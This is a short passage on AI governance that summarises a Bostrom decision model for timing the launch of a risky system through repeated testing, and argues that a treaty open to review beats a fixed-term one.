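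Uncertainty about the risk is less of a problem for an agreement with regular reviews, because governments don't have to make the whole decision at the start. Bostrom modelled a decision-maker who knows only that the risk of launching is between 1% and 99%. In the model, researchers retest the system each time their work cuts the remaining risk by a fifth, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk that remains. The best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. This gives a better expected result than choosing a date in advance, even though the tests can hardly distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. By the same reasoning, a treaty that governments can extend or end as they learn more is worth more than a fixed-term treaty of the same average length.
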